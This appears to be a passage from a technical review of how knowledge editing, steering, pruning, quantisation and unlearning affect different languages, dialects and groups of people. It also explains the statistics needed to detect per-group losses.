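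In practice, the keys have at least a small component in almost every direction, so the method must use an approximate null space and can't protect earlier edits completely. It represents the model's original knowledge with a sample of facts from Wikipedia. If that sample omits a language, the method does nothing explicit to protect the model's original knowledge in that language.

The table shows average results for Llama 3 8B after all 2,400 edits. The general score combines four multilingual tests, including answering questions about a passage and finding names in a text. In the last row, the researchers edited only in English and used machine translation for the other languages.

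| Method | New answer given (%) | General score |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 31.2 | 69.3 |
| MEMIT | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 80.3 | 60.6 |
| LangEdit | 82.5 | 66.2 |
| AlphaEdit in English, plus translation | 63.0 | 75.5 |

LangEdit did slightly better than AlphaEdit on the new facts and recovered nearly two thirds of the lost general ability. Editing only in English preserved general ability best but made fewer corrections, the same trade-off between reach and damage as before.

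The results differed widely between languages, which the averages don't show. To measure interference, Sun and colleagues compared a model edited in all six languages with six models each edited in only one. With AlphaEdit, the six-language model's general score was 3.2–15.2 points lower, depending on the language. LangEdit reduced the gap to 0.2–9.3 points.

Sun and colleagues attribute these losses to interference between languages, but the combined model also received six times as many edits as each separate model. Long runs of edits damage models even in a single language, so the number of edits may account for some of the loss. A model with 2,400 English edits would be a fairer comparison.

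They also tested whether the edits carried over to a language they had left out. Success in the omitted language was 56–59%, up from 30–32% before the edits. This gain was only about half of what they got by editing in all six languages, even though the omitted language was always a close relative of an edited one, such as Dutch in a test with English and German.

### A cap calibrated in English

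Steering raises a different problem, because a developer may calibrate it in one language and then apply it to all of them. In the SteerScope tests described earlier, most methods reduced the relevance of responses more in four other languages than in English. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, November 2026) suggests one way such differences could arise. It examines how activation capping, a form of steering, would affect Qwen3-32B in 31 languages.

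Activation capping aims to stop a chatbot from drifting out of its role as a helpful assistant. It uses a direction called the Assistant Axis, which runs from the model's average activation when it plays a character, such as a pirate or a ghost, to its average activation when it answers normally. For an axis $u$ of length one and a threshold $\tau$, the rule is

$$h \leftarrow h + \max(0,\ \tau - h\cdot u)\,u$$

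Despite its name, the cap sets a minimum. It raises any activation that isn't far enough towards the assistant end to a threshold, and leaves the others unchanged. Suppose the threshold is 10, and the typical activation is 11 in English, 8 in Spanish and 3 in Swahili. The cap would leave the English activation unchanged, raise the Spanish one by 2 and raise the Swahili one by 7.

Real activations followed the same pattern. Yoo and colleagues asked the same questions in each language, without instructing the model to play a character, and averaged the activations to find its "default state". Only the English default state was above the threshold, which earlier researchers had calibrated in English. The other 30 were below it, and the shortfall tended to be larger for languages that make up less of the web (rank correlation 0.83). The cap would therefore move activations furthest in the lowest-resource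 languages. It would still change some English activations, because the threshold was the 25th percentile of the calibration data, but it would not change the English default state.

The direction of the push may also work better for some languages than others. When the researchers calculated a separate axis for each language, its cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.91 for Spanish to 0.38 for Swahili. Two separate calculations of the Swahili axis had a similarity of 0.89 to each other, so noise probably doesn't explain its low similarity to the English one. A one-unit push along the English axis therefore moves an activation 0.38 units along the Swahili axis and about 0.93 units at right angles to it.

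Yoo and colleagues measured how far the cap would move each language's default state. This is good evidence that the intervention is uneven, but they didn't test whether the capped model would give worse answers, so capability loss may not be uneven. A large push might do no harm, or might even help. A developer could check by asking the same questions in each language with the cap on and off. Yoo and colleagues suggest that thresholds may need separate calibration for each language, and this test would show whether the calibration is worth the effort.

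A language model translated all the prompts and nobody checked the translations, so errors in less common languages could account for part of the pattern. The link between a language's share of the web and its default state also appeared in Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, so it probably isn't peculiar to Qwen.

### Replies in the wrong language

Steering can also coincide with a more obvious failure, in which the model stops using the user's language. In *A Universal Vibe?*, Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026) used a single steering vector to make Gemma-2-9B-IT write more or less formally in nine languages. They built the vector from features that responded to slang in English, Hebrew and Russian. It changed the formality of the text in all nine languages, including six they hadn't used to build it.

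About 10% of the roughly 1,080 outputs were in the wrong language, mostly English. The model replied in the right language more than 95% of the time for Hebrew, Russian and Japanese prompts, and more than 80% of the time for the other languages. It switched languages more often when the researchers steered it towards informal text. They suggest that this is because English dominates the model's informal style. Even features that detected slang only in Hebrew or Russian often made English words more likely, which supports this explanation.

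The 10% includes outputs at zero strength, so it isn't the rate at which steering causes switching. The prompts were short, unfinished sentences such as "I think that...", which give the model less text in the user's language than most real requests do. Still, switching became more common as the steering got more informal, which suggests steering caused at least some of it.

A measure of formality alone could miss replies in the wrong language. A casual English reply to an Amharic prompt would count as a success, even though it would be useless to someone who can't read English. A developer who steers tone should report the share of replies in the right language for each language, with and without steering.

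### Dialects of English

Effects on dialects are harder to test because everyone in the comparison may appear to be using the same language. Ryan, Held and Yang studied preference training, which teaches a model to produce the kinds of answers that people rate highly. In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024), they found that this training created disparities between English dialects, although it improved ability in several other languages. Preference training changes a model's behaviour broadly, so their findings don't show whether targeted edits have the same effects.

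*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) provides more direct evidence, from an attempt to reduce dialect bias by steering six open models with 14–70 billion weights. African American English (AAE) is a dialect with its own consistent grammar, spoken by more than 30 million people. The researchers collected over 17,000 tweets in AAE and used a language model to translate each into Standard American English. They then gave the models the first part of a tweet and asked which of two endings, one in each dialect, followed better. Most models preferred the standard ending even when the tweet began in AAE.

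To make a steering vector, the researchers subtracted the average activation for the standard versions from the average for the AAE versions. They added it at the four layers that seemed to influence the preference most, giving more weight to the more influential ones. The table shows the percentage of times each model chose the ending that matched the dialect of the beginning, and how much steering raised the perplexity of standard text.

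| Model | AAE, before | AAE, after | Standard, before | Standard, after | Rise in perplexity, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 39.3 | 58.3 | 89.1 | 88.7 | 4.5% |
| Phi-3 | 32.6 | 56.9 | 79.7 | 78.2 | 19.4% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 29.5 | 50.1 | 88.6 | 88.4 | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 43.8 | 66.2 | 75.5 | 72.6 | 0.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 42.9 | 61.0 | 82.9 | 83.3 | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41.3 | 65.4 | 88.6 | 87.7 | 1.3% |

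Matching in AAE rose by 18–24 points, while matching in standard English stayed within 3 points of its original level in every model. The main side effect on standard English was in Phi-3, which predicted standard text considerably less well after steering. In a blind comparison, three native AAE speakers on the research team judged the steered text a better match for the dialect 73% of the time and the original text 10% of the time.

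The matching rates depend on where the researchers split each tweet, because a bad split can make the mismatched ending ungrammatical. With a different split, Phi-4 chose the AAE ending 60% of the time without steering. The rates themselves are therefore unreliable, but the comparison before and after steering used the same splits. It is also unclear how many users would want the change. The paper cites research in which Black users said they wanted to choose when a model uses AAE, and a developer who applied the vector to every response would take that choice away.

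The researchers also checked whether steering harmed general ability. Overall scores on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, changed by no more than 2.5 percentage points, which is within sampling error. Both tests are in standard English, so the results offer some reassurance for people who write that way but can't show whether the steered models still solve problems asked in AAE. A developer could test this with ReDial, a benchmark of about 1,200 reasoning problems that AAE speakers rewrote in their dialect, by running both versions of each problem before and after steering.

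## Does removing parts of a model hurt some groups more?

Removing parts of a model can hurt some groups much more than others, although in some tests the worst-off group improves. Most of the evidence comes from pruning, which deletes a large share of a model's weights to save memory and computation. Researchers have measured how pruning affects different groups since at least 2020, but they have done this far less often for targeted ablation.

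Ablation removes a few weights or components because they matter for some behaviour, while pruning usually removes many that seem to matter least, such as the weights closest to zero. Developers often train a model further during or after pruning, which repairs some of the damage. The amount removed is therefore a poor guide to the harm. Bair and colleagues badly damaged a model's ability to do maths by zeroing five attention heads, whereas the image classifier described next lost only 1.3 points of accuracy when 95% of its weights were removed. Pruning studies are evidence that losses can be uneven, but they are weaker evidence of how large the losses from an ablation would be.

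### A face classifier that lost 95% of its weights

Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, trained a small image network to tell whether celebrities in photographs had blond hair. They removed weights gradually during training, and trained 30 models at each level of pruning to reduce the effect of chance differences between training runs. Removing 95% of the weights lowered average accuracy from 94.73% to 93.39%. The table shows error rates by group, averaged over 10 models.

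| Group | Error, unpruned | Error, pruned | Rise in points | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 5.30% | 6.61% | 1.31 | 25% |
| Women | 7.15% | 8.92% | 1.77 | 25% |
| Men | 2.37% | 2.95% | 0.58 | 24% |
| Older people | 5.73% | 7.78% | 2.05 | 36% |
| Younger people | 5.17% | 6.23% | 1.06 | 21% |
| Older men | 2.50% | 3.73% | 1.23 | 49% |
| Younger men | 2.28% | 2.47% | 0.19 | 8% |

The clearest difference is by age. Errors rose by about twice as many points for older people as for younger people, and by more than six times as many for older men as for younger men.

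Which gender was hurt more depends on the measure. Hooker and colleagues emphasise the false positive rate, the share of non-blond people whom the model wrongly called blond. It rose by 50% for men and 6% for women, but only by 0.46 and 0.27 percentage points. They link the larger relative rise for men to the rarity of blond men, who made up 0.85% of the training images, against 14% for blond women. The share of blond people whom the model missed rose more for women, from 19.1% to 26.8%, than for men, from 62.7% to 67.9%.

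Even with only 30% of the weights removed, the most common prediction across the 30 models changed for 555 images, although average accuracy rose very slightly. Images whose predictions changed tended to have attributes that were rare in the training data.

### Why one group might lose more

*Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy* (Tran, Kim and colleagues, 2022) offers a mathematical explanation based on each group's loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss across all cases. A group that supplies most of the cases ends up near its own lowest loss, but a small group may not, because lowering its loss further would raise the average. Pruning then changes the weights. This changes little for a group that is near its lowest loss and whose loss rises slowly around that point. It can do much more harm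 to a group whose loss is still changing steeply with the weights, or whose loss rises sharply on either side of its lowest point.

The slope for group $a$ is its gradient, $g_a$. The curvature, $\lambda_a$, is how quickly that slope changes in the most sharply curved direction (formally, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives). If $d$ is the distance between the old weights and the new ones, the rise in the group's loss, $R_a$, satisfies

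$$R_a \le \lVert g_a \rVert\, d + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_a d^2 + O(d^3)$$

The first term is slope times distance, the second allows for the slope getting steeper along the way, and the last covers smaller corrections. If $d$ is 0.1 and we ignore the corrections, a group with a slope of 0.1 and a curvature of 2 can lose at most 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. A group with a slope of 1 and a curvature of 10 can lose up to 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15.

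Small groups tend to have steeper slopes. When training on two groups has converged, the overall slope is zero, so the two groups' slopes must cancel once each is weighted by its number of cases:

$$n_A g_A + n_B g_B = 0$$

If A has nine times as many cases as B, then B's slope is nine times as steep. The same equation helps explain why averages hide the harm. A small move that raises B's total loss lowers A's by the same amount, so the average across both groups barely changes. The move could also help B and hurt A, but A's average loss per case would then rise by only a ninth as much as B's falls.

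Curvature depends partly on how certain the model is. Tran and colleagues show that, for a classifier that gives "yes" a probability $p$, the limit on curvature includes the factor $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when the model is undecided and about 0.01 when it is 99% sure. This fits the earlier point that groups with narrow margins are easier to harm.

They tested the theory on UTKFace, a set of face photographs in which white people made up 42% of the images and a group labelled "Others" made up 7%. As they pruned more weights, accuracy for white people stayed level or rose, while accuracy for "Others" fell drastically.

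The formula isn't specific to pruning, so it also applies to a knowledge edit or an ablation that changes the weights slightly. But it gives only an upper limit on the harm, and the corrections can be large when most of the weights are removed. The argument about small groups also assumes that training has minimised the average loss on these groups' data. That is doubtful for a chatbot that was trained in several ways and whose users write prompts unlike its training text.

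### When the worst-off group improves

Removing parts of a model doesn't always hurt small groups. In *Are Compressed Language Models Less Subgroup Robust?*, Gee, Zugarini and Quadrianto (2024) applied 18 compression settings to BERT and recorded the lowest accuracy of any group in three datasets. Some settings removed whole attention heads, which is closer to ablation than deleting scattered weights is. The table shows how many settings lowered or raised the worst group's accuracy, and gives that accuracy in percent for two levels of head removal.

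| Dataset and task | Settings that lowered it | Settings that raised it | No compression | 20% of heads removed | 80% of heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI: does one sentence follow from another? | 16 | 2 | 64.1 | 61.2 | 52.6 |
| SCOTUS: what is a US Supreme Court opinion about? | 17 | 1 | 50.4 | 44.0 | 33.3 |
| CivilComments: is an online comment toxic? | 7 | 11 | 52.2 | 56.6 | 52.9 |

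Gee and colleagues suggest that the full-size BERT overfits on CivilComments, so a smaller model learns patterns that hold more widely. The compression method mattered as well as the amount. Two ways of quantising the model after training cut the worst group's accuracy to 35–37%, although average accuracy fell by only about half a point. A third, which prepared the model for quantisation during training, raised the worst group's accuracy to 60%.

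Most of these groups are categories of text, not groups of people. In MultiNLI they depend on whether a sentence contains a word such as "never", and in SCOTUS on the topic and political direction of a decision. Some SCOTUS groups have only three to six test cases, so a single error can change their accuracy by 17–33 points. CivilComments records whether a comment mentions a group such as women or Muslims, but the groups that improved were toxic comments with and without such a mention. The study is good evidence that compression doesn't always hurt the smallest group, but it is little help in estimating how often a group of people would gain.

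### Speakers, subjects and languages in newer models

The most relevant recent evidence comes from *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar, 2026), which studied a system that transcribes speech by connecting Whisper, a speech recognition model, to a language model with 3 billion weights. The researchers removed Whisper's top layers two at a time, retraining the small network that connects the two models after each removal. They tested the system on 26,417 recordings of people reading English aloud, who had stated their own ethnicity. The table shows word error rates, in percent, for the largest version of Whisper.

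| Layers removed (of 32) | Everyone | Black | Native American | White | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.6 | 27.2 | 21.5 | 20.6 | 13.7 |
| 2 | 21.1 | 28.1 | 19.0 | 20.1 | 13.1 |
| 4 | 25.2 | 34.3 | 22.1 | 22.7 | 16.3 |
| 8 | 37.6 | 51.0 | 33.5 | 31.7 | 26.5 |

A developer who saw only the overall error rate would probably have welcomed the first cut, although it made the system worse for Black speakers, who already had the highest error rate. Their rate rose by 0.9 points, a statistically significant change (p = 0.009), but the researchers tested seven groups and trained each version only once, so some of the rise could come from chance in the retraining. The pattern after deeper cuts is harder to attribute to chance. After eight layers were removed, the gap between the error rates of Black and Asian speakers had grown from 13.5 to 24.5 points, though the ratio of the two rates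 had fallen slightly, from 1.99 to 1.92.

The hidden loss did not appear in a second set of English recordings. There, the first cut raised the error rate for everyone, and speakers with Indian or other South Asian accents still had an error rate about 1.4 times that of US speakers. Further training did not remove the differences between groups. When Kolluri and colleagues fine-tuned a small set of added weights in the language model, every group improved, but with ten layers removed the error rate fell by 8.0 points for Asian speakers and only 3.3 for Black speakers.

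*The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Semenova and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 compression methods on three text models with 8–9 billion weights. Removing 15% of Llama-3.1-8B's layers made it choose stereotyped answers about 7 points more often in test items about men and 9 points less often in those about women, so the overall score barely moved. The paper also looked for the worst-affected groups, but such estimates can be unreliable. In one compressed version of Qwen-3-8B, stereotyped answers about people with Down's syndrome rose by 37.5 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 17 points to a rise of 74.

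Even mild compression made 22–35% of the models' previously right answers wrong on PopQA, a set of factual questions. Perhaps surprisingly, when Wu and colleagues removed 5% of the layers, the loss was smaller for the most obscure facts (19%) than for the rest (38–40%). Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they updated facts, although the pattern was less consistent on a second set of questions. The compressed models were still more accurate on well-known things, so people who ask mostly about obscure ones would still get the worst answers.

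Quantisation removes no part of the model, so it is a more distant relative of ablation. Its effects by language vary a lot:

- *Language-Conditional Dequantization* (2026) reports that storing the weights of Qwen2.5-3B in 3 bits multiplied perplexity by 1.35 in English, 3.49 in Korean and 4.37 in Arabic. The researchers had calibrated the method in English. A small correction added afterwards recovered 70–83% of the loss in Arabic, Japanese, Chinese and Korean.
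- In *The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (2026), the effect on small models' English exam scores ranged from a gain of 0.2% to a loss of 5.4%. One quantised model scored 3.6% in Hindi and Yoruba, where guessing would score 10%, which suggests that it often failed to give a valid answer at all.
- *Quantization Effects on Bangla Language Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-OSS lost 37% of its score on a Bangla exam and Llama lost 7%, while Qwen improved slightly.
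- For machine translation, *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation* (2025) found larger losses in languages where the model had started with lower scores.

The earlier test of Llama 3.3 70B found no disproportionate loss in languages other than English, so a developer can't assume that results from one model will hold for another model or for a different number of bits.

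### Putting a limit on each group's loss

Instead of only measuring uneven losses, a developer can try to prevent them during training. Hashemizadeh and colleagues did this by retraining pruned image models under a limit, $\epsilon$, on each group's excess accuracy gap, $\psi_g$. Every group has a penalty weight, $\lambda_g$ (unrelated to the curvature above), which starts at zero and changes at each step of training:

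$$\lambda_g \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda_g + \eta(\psi_g - \epsilon)\big)$$

Here $\eta$ sets how fast the penalty changes. A group's penalty grows while its excess gap is above the limit, which gives that group more weight in training, and shrinks once the gap is below the limit. A small group may have only one or two cases in each batch of training data, so the method estimates the group's accuracy from its most recent results across many batches.

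The table compares this method with ordinary retraining. It shows the largest excess gap of any group, in points.

| Dataset, groups and share of weights removed | Limit | Training data, ordinary | Training data, with limits | New data, ordinary | New data, with limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace, by race, 99% | 2 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| UTKFace, by race and gender, 90% | 3 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 2.3 |
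| UTKFace, by race and gender, 92.5% | 3 | 30.7 | 2.3 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| CIFAR-100, by type of object, 92.5% | 2 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 14.3 | 13.8 |

The limits worked on the training data in every case but helped little on new images. On new CIFAR-100 images, the worst gap was nearly seven times the limit. One reason is that the pruned model met the limit by memorising the training images. It got 99.6% of those right but only 65% of the new ones.

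Some of the 13.8 points may also be noise, because each type of object has only 100 test images. If a fifth of the images changed between right and wrong by chance, the largest of 100 such gaps would typically be about 11 points even if pruning affected every type equally. The face results look better, but with faces, ordinary retraining also came close to the limits on new data.

Making a model's accuracy more equal across groups can also make it less accurate for most of them. Tran and colleagues tried to equalise the groups' losses directly in a small network with 90% of its weights removed. The accuracy gap between the best and worst age groups fell from 13.4 to 5.0 percentage points, but overall accuracy fell from 55.9% to 47.2%.

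So a developer who trains with such limits still has to check every group on data not used in training. A later section covers using such limits as a rule for releasing an edited model.

### Unlearning

Unlearning can aim to make a model forget a topic, or to remove the influence of particular training data without retraining from scratch. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) suggests that developers have not yet used unlearning widely in public models. When the aim is privacy, the people at risk are those whose data the model was supposed to forget, even if they never use the model.

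Researchers usually test unlearning on randomly chosen records, which rarely include unusual ones. Wei, Li and colleagues (2025) compared random records with rare ones in *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning*. In one experiment, they trained GPT-2 on emails from the company Enron and then made it unlearn 1% of them. They ran the test with random emails, the same emails with each phone number's area code changed to the rarest one in the data, and real emails that contained rare area codes. Changing only the area code ruled out other differences between the emails.

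They measured leakage by testing how well an attacker could tell the "forgotten" emails from emails that the model had never seen:

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}$$

AUC is the chance that the attack ranks a forgotten email as more familiar than an unseen one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The retrained model never saw the forgotten emails, so the ideal leakage is zero. The table shows the results for one attack and two unlearning methods.

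| | Random emails | Same emails, rare area code | Real emails, rare area codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.190 | 0.283 | 0.340 |
| After gradient ascent | 0.089 | 0.140 | 0.127 |
| After SCRUB | 0.167 | 0.251 | 0.321 |

Across their experiments, leakage was usually at least 20% higher for rare data. But the first row shows that GPT-2 had memorised the rare emails more strongly to begin with. Gradient ascent removed 53% of the leakage for random emails, 51% for the altered ones and 63% for the real rare ones, so it wasn't less effective on rare data. SCRUB removed 12%, 11% and 6% respectively. Most of the inequality therefore existed before the unlearning, which did not correct it. Results for Llama 2 7B were more mixed, because some methods overshot and gave scores well below zero, and in several of those cases the rare data ended up closer to the ideal.

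Wei and colleagues use "minority" for any rare value, including rare email domains and years of court judgments, so their results don't show that ethnic minorities are less well protected, although people with names or addresses that are rare in the training data might be. They propose reporting the worst result of the three tests instead of only the result for random records.

Unlearning can also affect a model's accuracy for a group if many of the group's members ask the developer to delete their data. In *Fair Machine Unlearning*, Oesterling, Ma and colleagues (2024) warn of a feedback loop in which deletions make a model less accurate for a group, leading more of its members to leave. They tested this only with simple statistical models, and not every test showed harm. On an income dataset, ordinary unlearning methods reduced the gap in error rates between racial groups even when all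 the deleted records came from the minority.

The effects of unlearning can also differ by language. According to *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* (2025), earlier work found that unlearning with English data largely fails to remove the same information in other languages. Someone whose details appear in several languages could therefore remain exposed even if a test in English no longer reveals them. The paper itself found that English-only unlearning can make a multilingual model answer questions in the wrong language, which harms users unconnected to the deleted data.

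## How many test cases does each group need?

To detect a loss of 3 percentage points in one group, a developer typically needs about 800 test cases from that group, or nearly twice as many per group when testing 20 groups at once. These numbers apply when the developer tests the model on the same cases before and after the edit. With different cases for each version, the developer would need nearly four times as many per version. Some groups in earlier sections had far fewer cases. Religion, for example, had 78 StereoSet items.

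### Why run the same cases twice?

If a developer tests the original and edited models on different questions, the edit may look harmful only because the edited model's questions were harder. Using the same questions for both models removes this problem and allows a more sensitive test, which Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, adapted from a 1947 paper by the statistician Quinn McNemar. The test uses only the cases that flip from right to wrong or from wrong to right, because a case that both models get right, or both get wrong, is no evidence that either is better.

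If the edit did no net harm, an answer that changed was as likely to go from right to wrong as from wrong to right, like a fair coin toss. Suppose that in a group with 780 cases, 47 answers go from right to wrong and 23 go from wrong to right, a net loss of about 3 points. Seventy coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven only about 0.6% of the time, so chance is a poor explanation. In a group with 100 cases, the same loss might come from 6 answers going from right to wrong and 3 from wrong to right. Nine tosses would give a split at least that uneven 51% of the time, so this result is hardly evidence of harm.

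Kübler and colleagues suggest saving money by dropping cases that are unlikely to flip. They removed almost half of one large exam this way and kept most of the flips. A developer who does this must still count the dropped cases when calculating each group's loss, or the loss will look too big. Also, the next edit may flip different cases.

### The calculation for one group

Before running the test, the developer can work out how many cases it needs. Let $p$ be the share of cases that flip in either direction and $\delta$ the net loss. Each case scores 1 if it flips to wrong, −1 if it flips to right and 0 otherwise. The variance of this score is $p$ if there is no net loss and $p - \delta^2$ if there is. The number of cases needed is approximately

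$$n = \frac{\big(z_{\alpha/2}\sqrt{p} + z_{\beta}\sqrt{p-\delta^2}\big)^2}{\delta^2}$$

The two $z$ values set the acceptable risks of error. With $z_{\alpha/2} = 1.96$, an edit that does no net harm triggers an alarm 5% of the time. With $z_\beta = 0.84$, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a real loss of size $\delta$, which is called its power.

Suppose 6% of a group's cases flip to wrong and 3% flip to right. Then $p$ is 0.09, $\delta$ is 0.03, and the developer needs about 780 cases. If the developer instead tests each version on a separate sample, and the original model's accuracy is 80%, the variances of the two scores add and the developer needs about 2,900 cases for each version. The table shows how the number of cases needed for the paired test changes with the size of the loss and the flip rate.

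| Cases that flip | To detect a 5-point loss | 3-point loss | 1-point loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 150 | 430 | 3,900 |
| 9% | 280 | 780 | 7,100 |
| 20% | 630 | 1,740 | 15,700 |

Detecting a loss half as large takes about four times as many cases. The number of cases also depends heavily on the flip rate, which developers can't guess from how hard the questions are. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original. The median flip rate was 12% across both collections of comparisons and 4.8% in the newer one. An edit that changes only what it should would probably flip fewer answers than compression does, but a developer can check this with a small pilot test.

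The formula relies on a normal approximation, which is poor for small groups. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against the usual error bars for tests with fewer than a few hundred cases, and finds that bootstrap intervals, a popular alternative that resamples the data, also perform poorly. The coin-toss calculation is exact, so it still works for small groups. With 78 cases and a 9% flip rate, there would be about seven flips, and all seven would have to be in the same direction for the result to be significant at the 5% level.

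### When 800 cases are really 280

These figures assume that the cases are independent, which they often aren't. If 40 people each write 20 prompts, their prompts share a vocabulary and a set of interests. With $m$ prompts per person and a correlation of $\rho$ between the changes in one person's results, the number of independent cases to which $n$ prompts are equivalent is about

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

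If $\rho$ is only 0.1, the 800 prompts are worth about 280.

Treating test cases from the same person as independent can produce false findings. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed how five commercial speech recognition systems performed on 4,282 recordings of 105 people. Treating the recordings as independent made race and gender appear to interact, so that the error rate for Black men, for example, wasn't just the effect of race plus the effect of gender. Averaging the results for each person first made the evidence for an interaction disappear.

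Translated questions have the same problem. The 2,500 questions in MGSM, a set of school maths problems, are 250 problems in ten languages. Miller (2024) found in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that accounting for this repetition made the standard error of the overall score 1.88 times as large, equivalent to having about 700 independent questions. Each problem appears only once within a language, so the correction matters mainly when a developer pools several languages into one group.

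### Randomness in the model's answers

Some answers flip even if nobody edits the model. Kübler and colleagues note that turning off the randomness in a chatbot's replies doesn't fully prevent this, because small rounding errors vary with the hardware and with which requests the computer processes together.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured this noise by testing 40 combinations of model and settings twice each. On 180 prompts about self-interest, such as whether the model would accept more power than it needed, two runs of the same model typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% intervals wrongly indicated a change in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

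Asking each question several times reduces this noise. With $K$ answers per question, Miller gives the number of questions needed as

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2}{\delta^2}\left(\omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{before}}^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{after}}^2}{K}\right)$$

Here $\omega^2$ is how much the edit's true effect varies between questions, and each $\sigma^2$ is the variance from randomness in one version's answers. If two runs of the same version disagree on 5% of cases in the worked example, collecting five answers per case from each version would reduce the requirement from 780 cases to about 430. But this would take 4,300 responses instead of 1,560, and more repeats could not reduce the requirement below about 340 cases. Repeats are therefore most useful for small groups, where new cases are harder to get than computing time.

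Wang (2025) found in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that when two models are compared on the same questions, randomness in their answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. On a test with 164 coding problems, two typical models had to differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant with separate samples, 8 points with paired samples, and only 2–4 points with paired samples and repeated answers.

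### Testing 20 groups at once

If an edit harms none of 20 groups and the developer tests each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%, assuming the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction keeps this chance at or below 5% by dividing the 5% level by the number of tests, so the developer tests each group at the 0.25% level. In the worked example, this raises the requirement from 780 to about 1,490 cases per group.

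The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict. It allows some false alarms but is designed to keep them to at most 5% of all alarms on average. The developer ranks the groups' p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank $k$ with $0.05 \times k/20$. They find the last p-value that is under its limit, and flag that group and every group with a smaller p-value. In this invented example, the other 15 p-values are all above 0.05.

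| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0025 | 0.0050 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.0025 | 0.0075 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.0025 | 0.0100 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.0025 | 0.0125 |

Bonferroni flags one group and Benjamini–Hochberg flags four. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* used Benjamini–Hochberg on its matrix of behaviours. The matrix for Gemma-3-4B required about 3,400 tests, which could have produced about 170 false alarms without a correction.

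For an edit, I'd expect missed harm to cost more than a false alarm, which only leads to more testing.

 It therefore makes sense to screen the groups with Benjamini–Hochberg and then retest the flagged ones on new cases.

The retest also gives a fairer estimate of the damage, because the worst result out of many is usually partly bad luck. If an edit flips 9% of cases but harms none of 20 groups, the worst-looking group will still appear to lose about 4 points on average with 200 cases per group, and about 2 points with 780. Kaplan chose to study self-interest partly because a small preliminary run had shown an 18-point drop on that topic after harmful training. On new questions, the drop was 12 points. The preliminary estimate was very imprecise, but some shrinkage is normal when researchers pick a result because it is large.

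### Why "no significant drop" doesn't show safety

In the group with 100 cases, the 3-point loss wasn't significant, but the 95% interval runs from a gain of about 3 points to a loss of about 9. A developer could truthfully report "no significant drop" even though the test could easily have missed a serious loss. This reassuring result is more likely in smaller groups.

A non-inferiority test avoids the problem by reversing the burden of proof. The developer first states a margin $m$, the largest loss they would consider acceptable. The test then assumes that the loss is at least that large until the data show otherwise. If $\hat\delta$ is the observed loss and $\hat p$ the observed flip rate, the group passes when

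$$\hat\delta + 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\hat p - \hat\delta^2}{n}} < m$$

Suppose a group has 780 cases, a 9% flip rate and a margin of 3 points. If the observed loss is 0.5 points, the true loss could plausibly be as high as about 2.3 points, so the group passes. If the observed loss is 1.5 points, the true loss could plausibly be as high as 3.3 points, so the group fails, even though an ordinary test would show no significant drop.

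If the edit causes no net loss, a group needs about 620 cases for an 80% chance of passing. If the edit causes a true net loss of 1 point, the group needs about 1,390 cases for the same chance. A developer who wants to claim that no group lost more than the margin needs every group to pass. If 20 unaffected groups each have an 80% chance of passing, all 20 will pass only about 1% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 1,550 cases per group.

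Singh found that published claims rarely meet this standard. Of 16 claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, none stated a margin in advance. In about 70% of the older comparisons and 78% of the newer ones, the data could neither show a difference nor establish that the two models were within 2 points. Singh also lists how many cases various benchmarks need, such as 2,164 for MMLU with a 2-point margin. These counts are right for a non-inferiority test but too low for the two-sided equivalence test that Singh recommends. When the true difference is zero, an equivalence test with these counts has about a 60% chance of passing, not the stated 80%.

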